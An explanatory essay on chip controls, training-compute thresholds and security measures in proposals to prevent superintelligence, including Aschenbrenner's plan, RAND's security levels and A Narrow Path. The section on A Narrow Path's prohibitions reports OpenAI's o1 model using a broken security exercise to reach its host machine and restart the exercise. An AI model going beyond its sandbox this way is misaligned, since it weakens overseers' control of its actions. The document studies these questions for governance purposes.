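# Chip controls and training caps in proposals to prevent the spread of superintelligence, 2024–2025

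## Why these plans control computing power, and why falling costs threaten them

Compute governance means regulating artificial intelligence through the chips and data centers it runs on. Several proposals published between June 2024 and November 2025 would use it to keep superintelligence, AI much better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, out of the wrong hands or out of everyone's. Some would apply controls earlier, to AGI, meaning AI that matches humans across cognitive tasks. The plans differ on how much to forbid and who should enforce it, but all of them depend on limiting who can train powerful AI, mostly by limiting chips or training runs. These limits all weaken over time because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less computing, and chips keep providing more computing per dollar. A limit that blocks a dangerous system this year may therefore permit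 the same system a few years later.

### Training, inference and the counting of operations

An AI model of the current kind consists of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts step by step until the model's outputs fit a vast body of data. Training a leading model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months. Inference is the running of the finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question, and it needs much less. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper by nineteen researchers at OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, put the need for running a single copy at perhaps a few dozen chips. Anyone who steals the weights therefore skips nearly the whole expense of making them. (Across millions of users the balance reverses, and inference can use far more computing in total than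 training did.)

Training compute is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures the speed of a chip or cluster. The law article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* likens total FLOP to the distance a car has traveled; FLOP/s would then be the car's speed. The difference matters when drafting limits, because even a slow cluster can exceed any cap on total operations if it runs long enough. What counts toward the total is also not fully settled. Most published estimates include only the final run of pre-training, the first large stage, and leave out test runs and post-training, the further training that follows.

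Clusters are usually measured in H100s, data-center chips that Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Nvidia's datasheet lists 80 gigabytes of memory, a power draw of up to 700 watts, and 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That speed assumes a mode in which the chip skips zeros, and the research group Epoch AI uses the figure without this mode, 989 trillion. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts other chips to H100-equivalents by dividing their peak 8-bit speed by the H100's, which makes one Google TPUv7 equal to about 2.3 H100s. Real performance can differ greatly from this ratio because of differences in memory, networking and software.

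At 40 percent of their peak 16-bit speed, a reasonable figure for a well-run training job, 1,000 H100 chips perform 10^24 operations in about 29 days. Performing 10^25 operations in the same time takes 10,000 chips, and 10^26 takes 100,000. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, so the smallest of these clusters needs about 1.4 megawatts and the largest about 140.

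### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Sastry and colleagues gave four reasons for regulating AI through its hardware: compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and its supply chain is concentrated.

Large AI clusters can be detected because they consume dozens of megawatts and fill buildings as big as several football fields, with cooling and power equipment to match. But an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and an inspector cannot tell from a satellite image which models are being trained there. Developers might also learn to spread one training run over many smaller sites.

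Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it and that two people cannot use the same capacity at once. Published data and algorithms have neither feature. Sastry and colleagues recall that the US government tried and failed in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips are also quantifiable, since inspectors can count them and look up their speed, whereas no comparable measure exists for the talent of a research team. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the same case but puts first the point that frontier AI requires large amounts of compute.

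Sastry and colleagues argued against relying on rules about how people use AI, which is how governments regulate most products. Each copy of a model needs so few chips that a regulator has little hope of finding them all, and thieves and hostile states would ignore the rules anyway. A model that can design a pathogen also does its damage far from the place where it runs. These are good reasons to act before training ends, but they don't show that controlling compute is enough. Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that narrow models with dangerous abilities may need little compute, and they listed algorithmic and hardware progress first among the problems of feasibility.

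If the training compute needed for some ability drops from 10^26 to 10^24 FLOP, a regulator's threshold goes out of date. The run also becomes harder to detect, because the cluster shrinks from an easily spotted 140 megawatts to 1.4 megawatts, small enough to fit in an ordinary industrial building.

### The supply chain in 2024 and in 2026

When Sastry and colleagues wrote, a different company dominated each of several steps in the AI chip supply chain. Nvidia had over 90 percent of the market for data-center GPUs, the type of chip most used for AI. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactured the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. To print the finest patterns onto silicon, it relied on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, made. High-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data, has since become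 another prominent chokepoint.

Manufacturing remains about as concentrated as it was. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has roughly 90 percent of advanced fabrication, and its *AI Chip Components* describes TSMC as essentially controlling the advanced packaging that joins processor and memory. *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?* (Lee, 2026) reports that ASML was still the only maker of EUV machines in September 2026, although China had reportedly begun mass-producing machines of an older type. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) put Chinese lithography at five machines a year against ASML's 130, and said China's EUV prototype had yet to make a chip. Three firms still share the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but Samsung is narrowing SK hynix's lead. Samsung's share of revenue reached 33 percent in the second quarter of 2026, according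 to *Samsung narrows HBM gap with SK hynix* (Jie, 2026), while EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* gives SK hynix 50 percent and Micron 18.

Chip design is the step that has become less concentrated. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* puts Nvidia at about 65.5 percent of the computing power that the leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google a clear second. The 2024 figure covered only GPUs, so comparing the two can't show a trend, but rules covering only Nvidia would now miss about a third of new capacity. Rules on manufacturing would miss much less, because the main designers all need the same few suppliers. Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used more than 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025.

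The remaining doubt concerns China, which has the strongest motive to build a separate supply chain. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, with memory as the main bottleneck. It also considers advanced Chinese lithography unlikely before 2030. Some of Huawei's output depends on gaps in the controls. In 2024 it obtained about $500 million of TSMC wafers through an intermediary, and it stockpiled foreign memory before US restrictions took effect.

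The chokepoints will probably hold until around the end of the decade, but export controls that keep a rival far behind in relative terms do not keep it under a fixed number of operations. Even at 4 percent of Nvidia's output, Huawei's 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, and by the calculation above, 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 operations in a month. Huawei's real margin over that amount is smaller than the ratio suggests, because half of its 2026 chips are a variant meant for inference and its software wastes more of their speed. Export controls also do not recall chips already sold, which Epoch AI puts at roughly 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch AI calculates that five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at that point, which would help anyone compiling a register, though the other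 29 percent would be harder to register.

### Thresholds already in law

Since 2023, governments have used training compute to decide which AI developers face extra requirements. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 FLOP. The model's developer must then notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The EU counts compute used for fine-tuning and generating synthetic data as well as for pre-training. California's Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, requires developers who train models with more than 10^26 operations to publish information about each new model and report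 critical safety incidents to the state. The largest companies must also publish a safety framework.

Crossing either threshold brings duties but does not forbid a training run. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* defends this use of a threshold, as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny, and argues that regulators should have a way to update it. Errors matter much more for a training cap, which is a legal limit on the compute of any one model. A reporting threshold that is off by a factor of ten means that some companies do needless paperwork or some models escape review, but a cap that is ten times too high may fail to prevent superintelligence.

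### How long a limit lasts

A simple model makes the problem of falling costs precise. Let C₀ be the training compute that a given ability needs today, and let g be the factor by which that need falls each year. After t years the ability needs C₀/g^t. Let L be the largest training run that can still go ahead, either because the law permits it or because enforcement misses it. Control over the ability ends in the year T when the falling need meets that limit:

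C₀/g^T = L

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

**T = ln(C₀/L) / ln(g)**

Suppose an ability takes 10^26 operations to train, the largest training run that gets past the controls uses 10^24, and the requirement falls threefold a year. The ratio C₀/L is 100, so a run of that size could produce the ability after ln(100)/ln(3) = 4.61/1.10, or 4.2 years. The actual rate has to be measured, but older estimates that the requirement halves every nine months (g of about 2.5) would extend this only to 5.0 years.

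Because of the logarithm, enforcers have to cut L steeply to gain a few years. At g = 3, cutting L by a factor of ten adds 2.1 years, and adding another 2.1 years requires another tenfold cut. In the example, L is already down to 1,000 H100s running for a month, about one twenty-thousandth of the computing power sold by the end of 2025. Slower progress helps more, since at g = 1.5 the original hundredfold gap lasts 11.4 years.

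The model omits several things, some of them important. It holds L fixed, which is right for a legal cap but overstates the time a secret project would need, since better chips let the same budget buy more computing power each year. Sastry and colleagues cite estimates that the GPU computing power a dollar buys doubles every two to two and a half years. At that rate, an evader who spends a constant amount on hardware would reach the threshold in about 3.3 years instead of 4.2. A forbidden system could also arrive later than T, which is only the date when it becomes possible for someone at the limit, who must still know the methods and want to build it. Nobody knows C₀ for superintelligence, so the plans could have more time than the example suggests if C₀ is far above any training run so far, or no time if it is already below L.

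The provisions in the plans act on different parts of this formula. Guarding AI projects' weights and research secrets addresses a danger the formula omits, because a thief who has the weights doesn't need to train a model. Tracking and locking chips reduces the size of the largest run that enforcement misses. A training cap sets the largest run the law permits, and the larger of these two runs determines T. Restrictions on research target g. They are the most intrusive provisions because they affect people and publications as well as hardware, but without them even a well-enforced cap has to keep falling.

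The main plans, in order of publication, are these. The proposal for a Compute Pause Button belongs to the same period.

- June 2024: *Situational Awareness*, by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with its call to secure AGI projects against theft
- October 2024: *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti, Tolga Bilge, Dave Kasten and James Newport
- March 2025: *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang
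- March 2025: *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute
- November 2025: a draft international agreement against the premature creation of superintelligence, by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI)

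## Calls to secure AGI projects against theft

In *Situational Awareness*, the earliest of these plans, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States and its allies should reach superintelligence before China, and that they would lose their lead unless they stopped China from stealing the technology. The plan sets no limit on the size of a training run. Aschenbrenner had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling AI smarter than people. Harris and Harris (2025) recount in *America's Superintelligence Project* that he criticized the company's security in an internal memo before it fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information.

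### The argument for putting security first

The argument starts from Aschenbrenner's forecast, in *The Free World Must Prevail*, the chapter on rivalry with China, that AGI would arrive around 2027. In *IV. The Project*, on the government's role, he expected superintelligence by 2030, after an "intelligence explosion" in which AI systems take over AI research and speed it up. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that these dates rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The dates have held up fairly well so far. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review from May 2026, found that most of the technical and infrastructure predictions it examined had come true, had gained support or were on track.

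The early date matters because new methods replace old ones. Most of the secrets that laboratories hold today would be obsolete in twenty years, but they may still help someone build AGI in two or three, and a date that close also leaves little time to build defenses.

The next premise is that spies can steal the two assets that matter, which *Lock Down the Labs*, the essay's chapter on security, lists: model weights and algorithmic secrets (the methods that make training work better). Aschenbrenner thought that stealing GPT-4 would have done China little good, but that the weights of an AI able to do AI research would let a competitor that was far behind start its own intelligence explosion at once. He considered protecting the secrets more urgent because laboratories were already working out the methods for AGI. An engineer at Google, probably the best defended of the AI companies, had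 taken AI code by pasting it into a notes application and exporting it as PDF files.

Aschenbrenner estimated that stealing American laboratories' algorithmic secrets could benefit a rival as much as having 10 to 100 times more compute. He assumed that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result by about half an order of magnitude a year (roughly a factor of three), which compounds to a factor of 10 over two years and 100 over four, and he expected American laboratories to be years ahead by default. The estimate extrapolates from a trend and depends on the size of the American lead. He also guessed that US export controls had tripled the cost of compute for Chinese laboratories, in which case a single leaked method that cut compute needs by a factor of three would offset the controls.

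Aschenbrenner also expected developers to run short of text to train on. To get past this "data wall", they would need new methods such as reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good results. A rival without those methods could not catch up by buying chips. He predicted that key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, but outsiders cannot easily tell whether he was right, because a successful theft of ideas may leave no public trace.

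### What Aschenbrenner asks for

Aschenbrenner would begin with the ordinary precautions of secretive trading firms, assuming that China had not yet turned its full espionage effort on AI. Over the following couple of years, security would rise to military levels. Data centers would be disconnected from outside networks and physically protected like the most secure military bases. This would apply to the clusters that run models as well as those that train them, since both hold the weights. Researchers would work in rooms built for classified information, after extreme vetting, under constant monitoring and with less freedom to leave their jobs. Several people would have to approve running any code, and the National Security Agency or a similar body would keep testing the defenses.

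He doubted that any company could do this alone. A security expert had told him that even after a private crash program, China could probably still steal the weights if it made them its first priority, and that only something close to a government project could reduce the probability to single digits. He predicted such a project by 2027 or 2028 in *IV. The Project*. The leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, and work with the Defense Department much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site, and the state would protect the data centers against sabotage and attack. The clusters would have to be in the United States, not in dictatorships that offered easy money.

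Harris and Harris report that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally recommended a "Manhattan Project for AGI" in 2024. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) sets out seven safety features for a program under direct government control. But Aschenbrenner's political forecast had not come true as of May 2026. According to *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, the laboratories had not merged, Congress had not appropriated trillions of dollars, and the government had loosened export controls.

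Under the plan, close allies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea would join the project, on the model of the secret wartime agreement by which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their work on the atomic bomb. A wider group of countries, including non-democracies, would be offered a bargain like the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence and promise not to use it offensively against them. In return, they would give up their own superintelligence projects, make safety commitments and accept restrictions on dual-use applications. The United States would make China an offer once it was clear that the United States would win.

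Aschenbrenner's reason for not seeking a treaty sooner is relevant to every later plan to cap training. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argued that arms control is stable when cheating gains little. The United States and the Soviet Union could cut their arsenals in the 1980s because each kept thousands of warheads, so secretly building more would not have let either overwhelm the other. But if a few months' lead in AI could be decisive, a country that broke an agreement might win outright before the others reacted, a problem he called "breakout".

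### RAND's five security levels

Aschenbrenner referred readers to work by the research organization RAND (2024) on what security against states would involve. RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* draws on interviews with 32 experts. It lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to armed break-ins, and defines five security levels (SLs) by the kind of attacker each should stop. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

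| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers who attack without choosing a target | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centers, review of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Copy-resistant software for all access to weights, two independent layers of security |
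| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

SL4 and SL5 differ in the attacker's priorities as well as its skill. The top cyber powers can mount SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year, whereas SL5 concerns the handful that such a state cares about most. RAND promised less for SL5, defining it as security that "could plausibly be claimed" to work, and in mid-2024 considered it impossible to achieve. Commercial models have to be online to serve customers, and RAND knew of no off-the-shelf way to defend a connected system against a determined and capable state. The experts disagreed most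 about the top levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a state's best operations.

Methods are harder to protect than weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended the RAND scale to methods with the help of 20 experts. Weights take up terabytes, so a defender can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers. An important method may take only a few lines of code to write down or a phone call to explain, and many people need to know it to do their work. The experts considered leaks through people highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. The main remedy is to let each person know only part of the method. At the upper levels of the scale, this means isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication.

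### Where the laboratories stand

Aschenbrenner pointed out that Google DeepMind rated itself 0 in 2024 on its own security scale of 0 to 4. Defenses have since improved. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3, which should stop criminals and insiders but not states.

In August 2025, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* found little planning for the higher security levels. Only Anthropic said it wanted to protect weights against states by the time AI dramatically accelerates AI progress, and it did not seem to be on track. Google DeepMind's planning stopped at SL4. In the talk *Security*, a leader of the SL5 Task Force said the group, around 40 people from across the industry, aims to make SL5 an option for American laboratories within three years. The design in RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* uses proven components,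 but its limited connectivity and fixed software would suit a government agency better than a company with millions of customers.

The April 2026 breach at Anthropic was much simpler than the attacks SL5 is meant to stop. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recounts that an unauthorized group reportedly used access meant for an outside contractor to reach Mythos Preview, a model in limited release, on the day the release program began. The group gained use of the model, which is a smaller loss than a copy of its weights because a company can end that use by closing the account. A rival could still benefit from such access by training another model on the answers. Reviewing suppliers' security is already part of SL2, so a company can have SL3 defenses in most places and still fail at a lower level in one.

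In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and stole private details about its technology. This is closer to the theft of methods that Aschenbrenner feared, although nobody has publicly shown how valuable the details were.

### Gladstone's call for a secure project

In April 2025 the brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, published a second call for security, based on a year of work and interviews with more than 100 specialists. They looked at how an enemy could destroy a project as well as at espionage, which had been Aschenbrenner's main subject. In November 2024 they toured a working data center worth about $2 billion with former special forces operators. One operator thought an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security estimated that repairs would take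 six months to a year. Simple, inexpensive additions could block the cheapest versions of the attack.

The supply chain will take longer to fix. Harris and Harris write that most electrical substations contain Chinese-made parts that could serve as back doors for sabotage. They also worried about baseboard management controllers, small chips that monitor a server's temperature and power and keep running when the server is off. Whoever controls such a chip has privileged access to the server, and one Taiwanese company, ASPEED, makes 70 percent of them. Moving production to the United States or its allies would take years. Edouard Harris told TIME, in *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, that dozens of sites might be impossible to upgrade and become "stranded assets".

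Harris and Harris wrote that until the laboratories are secure "there is no lead for us to lose". Their claim rests largely on anonymous insiders, some of whom said that states were regularly stealing leading models' weights. The published version also blacks out the details of the attacks, so outsiders can check the claims about suppliers much more easily than those about theft and sabotage.

If the claims are right, they create a difficulty for both plans. A short timeline makes security more urgent but also leaves less time to build it, and a project that started in 2025 with existing parts would have carried the weaknesses of those parts into the years when Aschenbrenner expected AGI. Harris and Harris accepted that perfect security was impossible and proposed to deter attacks by making them traceable, so that the United States could retaliate. They also wanted the project to disrupt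 similar projects in rival countries. (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in *Superintelligence Strategy*, consider it implausible to secure the laboratories against superpowers at all.)

### How long secrecy has to last

Under both calls, secrecy has to hold only for a limited time. Aschenbrenner wrote that a lead of one to two years would leave a reasonable margin for safety, while a lead of one to two months would leave none. With the longer lead, the leader could delay for six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion or use much of its computing for safety research. The best argument for the plan is that temporary secrecy is a far more modest requirement than keeping a dangerous ability out of reach for decades, and it needs no agreement with China.

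His estimate of what the secrets are worth can be converted into a lead time. Suppose a rival has as many chips as the leader but lacks secret methods that are worth an M-fold increase in compute. Let G be the factor by which the leader's effective compute (computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its methods) grows each year, and suppose the rival's grows just as fast. The rival then reaches any given level ln(M)/ln(G) years after the leader. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite estimates that training compute grows about fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, which makes G about 15. Secrets worth a factor of 10 then give a lead of 10 months, and secrets worth a factor of 100 give 20 months. If computing power stopped growing and only methods improved, the leads would be 2.1 and 4.2 years.

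The lead Aschenbrenner wanted is therefore possible on his own numbers, but only toward the upper end of his range while computing power grows this fast. A rival with fewer chips would be further behind. The calculation also assumes that the rival's researchers improve their methods at the same rate as the leader's. If they rediscover old methods faster than the leader finds new ones, M shrinks, and so does the lead, even without theft.

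Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give only a wide range for how long rediscovery takes, saying that some innovations confer an advantage for weeks, while others might do so for years. They add that competitors can easily notice and reverse-engineer some ideas, such as the reasoning model, which works through a problem step by step before answering. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's argument, because developers train such models with reinforcement learning, one of the methods he most wanted to protect. Less than eight months after his essay appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek published a paper on using reinforcement learning to train its own reasoning model.

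DeepSeek's models competed with leading American ones on several benchmarks and reportedly used about a tenth of the compute, at least partly because of better algorithms. The company's reported cost of $5.6 million covers only one final training run, and analysts estimate that it spent about $1.6 billion on servers in total. Outsiders also cannot rule out that stolen ideas helped. Still, the case is evidence against the assumption that American laboratories will be years ahead by default. Because DeepSeek published its methods, American secrecy could not have kept them from anyone else.

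Aschenbrenner's best historical example of what secrecy can achieve is from 1940, when Enrico Fermi found that graphite could work in a nuclear reactor and reluctantly agreed not to publish. The next year the German physicist Walther Bothe made a faulty measurement and concluded that graphite would not work. Without Fermi's result to check against, the German project turned to heavy water and never recovered. Secrecy mattered so much because Bothe made a mistake. Had he measured correctly, it would have delayed the German project by only a few months.

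Unlike methods, weights can't be rediscovered, so a rival has to steal them or pay for training. The defender has to stop every attempt at theft, and RAND warned that the chance of a theft grows with the number of attempts, even when each is unlikely to succeed. If ten independent operations each had a 5 percent chance, there would be about a 40 percent chance that at least one would succeed. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen methods are also of little direct use to a country without large numbers of chips, though that country could sell them. Guarding weights therefore matters most against North Korea, while guarding methods also matters against China.

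Security measures also slow research, which shortens the lead they are meant to protect. Aschenbrenner argued that keeping 90 percent of the pace was better than losing the whole advantage. That is plainly true if the slowdown is only 10 percent, which over three years means a loss of about four months of progress. A 50 percent slowdown would lose 18 months, most or all of the lead he wanted. The true figure is unknown, but *Implications of the AI Security Gap* predicts that security strong enough to keep out states would slow research a lot, including safety research.

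Someone must also be willing to give up some of the lead for safety. A lead over China doesn't help a company that fears being overtaken by another American company. Aschenbrenner recognized that Western laboratories would have to coordinate before any of them could risk slowing down, and the merger was his solution. Without it, better security might protect the country's lead while domestic competition kept anyone from using it for safety.

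*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival makes a dangerous race more likely. This effect is hard to measure, but Aschenbrenner's plan gives China a reason to hurry, because China would get an offer only after it had lost. Aschenbrenner himself worried that a losing side might try to sabotage Western projects.

The bargain with other countries has no end date, so it would have to last much longer than the lead, and the amount of computing power a signatory needed to break its promise would fall every year. Aschenbrenner relied on American military power, strengthened by superintelligence, to enforce the bargain. That power might make it hopeless for a late starter to try to overtake the United States. But he also feared that a state like North Korea could use superintelligence to design biological weapons, which it could do without catching up.

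## A Narrow Path and its twenty-year halt

*A Narrow Path*, published four months after Aschenbrenner's essay, would stop every country from building superintelligence for at least 20 years, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the United States to build it first. Its lead author, Andrea Miotti, founded and directs ControlAI, a nonprofit that works to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. The plan's premise is that nobody knows how to control AI far more capable than people. If that is right, the first country to build such AI gains nothing, because that country loses control along with everyone else.

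### Three phases

Phase 0, Safety, consists of national laws and regulators that governments could put in place immediately. If these work as intended, nobody develops superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, adds a treaty and international bodies so that rivalry between states or a rogue developer does not undo the first phase. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists learn how to build "transformative AI", which could automate a great deal of work but would remain a tool under human control.

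In the Future of Life Institute's *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*, a podcast interview recorded soon after publication, Miotti explained why the halt has to come first. Nobody yet knows at what level of intelligence AI becomes too powerful, so it isn't possible to set a limit safely below that level, as engineers do with the load on a bridge. Scaling laws, which relate training compute to performance, predict that a bigger training run will produce a better model, but not which abilities the model will have. Phase 2 is meant to supply the missing science, beginning with a way to measure intelligence.

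### Four prohibitions

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a later brief for lawmakers, lists four prohibitions that apply to models of any size. The first forbids superintelligence, but nobody can measure how close a model is to it, so preventing it depends mostly on the other three.

The second forbids AI systems to improve or develop other AI systems, because other limits would do little if a permitted model could design a stronger successor. *A Narrow Path* spares ordinary software by applying this ban only to "found systems", programs produced by mathematical optimization rather than written by a person. Miotti said that GPT-4 would not be allowed to contribute considerably to the development of GPT-5, but a company could use AI to transcribe a meeting about AI development, and Nvidia could use it to design chips. Miotti would leave cases in between to the courts,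 such as a researcher who has a model write code and then uses that code to improve the company's AI. Miotti acknowledged that OpenAI and Anthropic were already using their own models to speed up their engineers' work.

One early reader objected online that this ban would be either too unpopular to pass or too weak to matter. A Narrow Path's team replied that the definition of found systems limits the ban to a very small part of AI activity. Another reader pointed out that the definition covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. Both can be right, because the ban applies to most modern AI systems but prohibits only one use of them. That use is valuable to the laboratories, though, and they care most about the borderline cases.

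The third prohibition concerns systems that can escape their environment, the software or network that confines them. Miotti's example was a 2024 test in which OpenAI gave its o1 model a computer security exercise that happened to be broken. The model gained access to the machine hosting the exercise, started a new copy of the exercise and solved it. The model never left OpenAI's server, and people dispute whether this counts as an escape, so Miotti wanted outside inspectors to decide such cases.

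The fourth rule forbids "unbounded" AI. Before building or deploying a system, the developer must make a safety case, a robust argument that the system will not use any ability the regulator is worried about. The American version of the brief misstates this rule and, read literally, permits only systems for which nobody can make such a case. Such a case is easy to make for a program that reads cancer scans, and fairly easy for AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. A developer might satisfy the rule for a general model by showing that its training data contained no chemistry. But Miotti said that nobody had yet bounded a general system. Read strictly, the rule would therefore have stopped the leading general models of 2024 regardless of their training compute, and it may be the most restrictive part of Phase 0.

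### Licenses and their thresholds

ControlAI's brief proposes three licenses. A developer needs a training license to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, and must submit a risk-reduction plan that includes shutdown procedures. Cloud companies and data centers need a compute license if they operate at more than 10^17 FLOP/s. Anyone who builds an application on a licensed model needs an application license, which is automatic unless the application makes the model significantly more capable.

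The training threshold matches the EU's, but developers would need permission instead of only having to give notice. The threshold for a compute license is 10^17 FLOP/s, roughly the peak speed of 100 H100s, so nearly every commercial AI data center would need a license.

*A Narrow Path* would require holders of a compute license to track their hardware and check who their customers are. It also asks cloud providers to be able to shut down a model in an emergency. One reader worried that a company would hesitate because of the cost to itself, and suggested letting the regulator shut models down instead, with companies able to sue for damages if a shutdown was needless. Chip makers would have less to do at first, but would eventually build in controls that could check whether a training run has a valid license. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and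 Abecassis, 2025) gave such hardware controls its lowest readiness rating, reserved for measures without even a working prototype.

The regulator proposed in *A Narrow Path* could stop a training run, revoke licenses permanently and prosecute individuals. In extreme cases, it could dissolve a company and auction its assets. The American version of ControlAI's brief would put a commission like the Securities and Exchange Commission in charge. The president would nominate its members and the Senate would confirm them. Industry fees could fund the commission.

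A board of experts, advised by a scientific group, would set the thresholds and could change them as AI develops. ControlAI gives no timetable or formula for lowering them, which leaves the board free to respond to a sudden advance. But each reduction would require a new decision, and companies that had just come within reach of the threshold would oppose it. The American board would consult the industry, the military and intelligence agencies.

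The regulator may also approve runs far above 10^25 FLOP, so licensing does not cap training. Miotti described a separate measure that is closer to a cap, a limit on the total computing power of any single data center. It is meant to guarantee a long breakout time, the time a violator would need to build the forbidden system. Governments could adopt it without any new technology. Miotti thought a violator would have to smuggle in more chips and would still need years to train a much larger model.

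The number of years depends on the limit, which Miotti called "pretty high" in the interview without giving a number. A site at the 10^17 FLOP/s of the compute license, running at 40 percent of its peak, would need 7.9 years to perform 10^25 operations. A site ten times larger would need about 9.5 months. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, the operator of the smaller site could wait two years, train with the newer methods, and match the model trained with 10^25 operations after 2.9 years in total.

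The limit also applies to each site separately, so a developer could try to spread one training run over many sites. Miotti answered that slow connections between sites make this inefficient, and that international inspectors could catch it. How inefficient it is depends on the state of research. *The Closing Window* (2026), which examines how governments could keep the option of restraining AI, includes advances in distributed training among the research that a compute limit would have to restrict.

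### The 2023 treaty and the Phase 1 institutions

Phase 1 grew out of two proposals that Miotti helped to write in 2023. The first, a draft treaty for a global compute cap, set a "danger threshold" at 10^21 FLOP, above which states would regulate AI, and a "moratorium threshold" at 10^24, above which they would ban its development, possession and use, including by their armed forces. States would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the moratorium threshold, and the text acknowledged that dangerous systems would need less compute over time. The second proposal was for a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. *Taking control* (2023) gave the consortium the task of updating the thresholds.

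Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis designed MAGIC as the only organization that could develop the most advanced AI, while its member states enforced a moratorium on everyone else. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites it as one of several proposals for concrete international measures. Many other initiatives in the field rely on voluntary commitments or broad principles.

| | 2023 draft treaty | ControlAI's later brief |
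|---|---|---|
| Regulation begins | 10^21 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP for training, 10^17 FLOP/s for data centers |
| Outright ban | 10^24 FLOP, and human-level AI or superintelligence at any size | Superintelligence and three other kinds of AI, at any size |
| Who changes the thresholds | Yearly conference of states, later an international agency | National board of experts |
| How long it lasts | Until the agency has compelling evidence that it can build such AI safely | No fixed term |

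The later brief starts regulating models at ten times the training compute at which the draft treaty would have banned them outright, but it depends much more on judging what a system can do. That makes it less likely to forbid a harmless large model or miss a dangerous small one, but an inspector can check a count of operations more easily than a safety case.

The treaty left inspection, research and the setting of thresholds to one future agency, while *A Narrow Path* gives inspection and research to separate bodies. An International AI Safety Commission, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would monitor stocks of computing power and check that each country licenses its developers and enforces the safety conditions. A joint laboratory called GUARD would do more advanced research than private companies are allowed to do, under the level of security used for national secrets.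 Once it had shown its results to be safe, it would share them with member countries, in some cases only with their governments.

GUARD would give countries a reason to join and their scientists a legal place to work. It would also gather the most advanced methods in one place, and Miotti accepted that many of its results could help someone make weapons. The laboratory would need to keep its methods secret for as long as the halt lasted, and RAND's experts considered methods much harder to protect than model weights.

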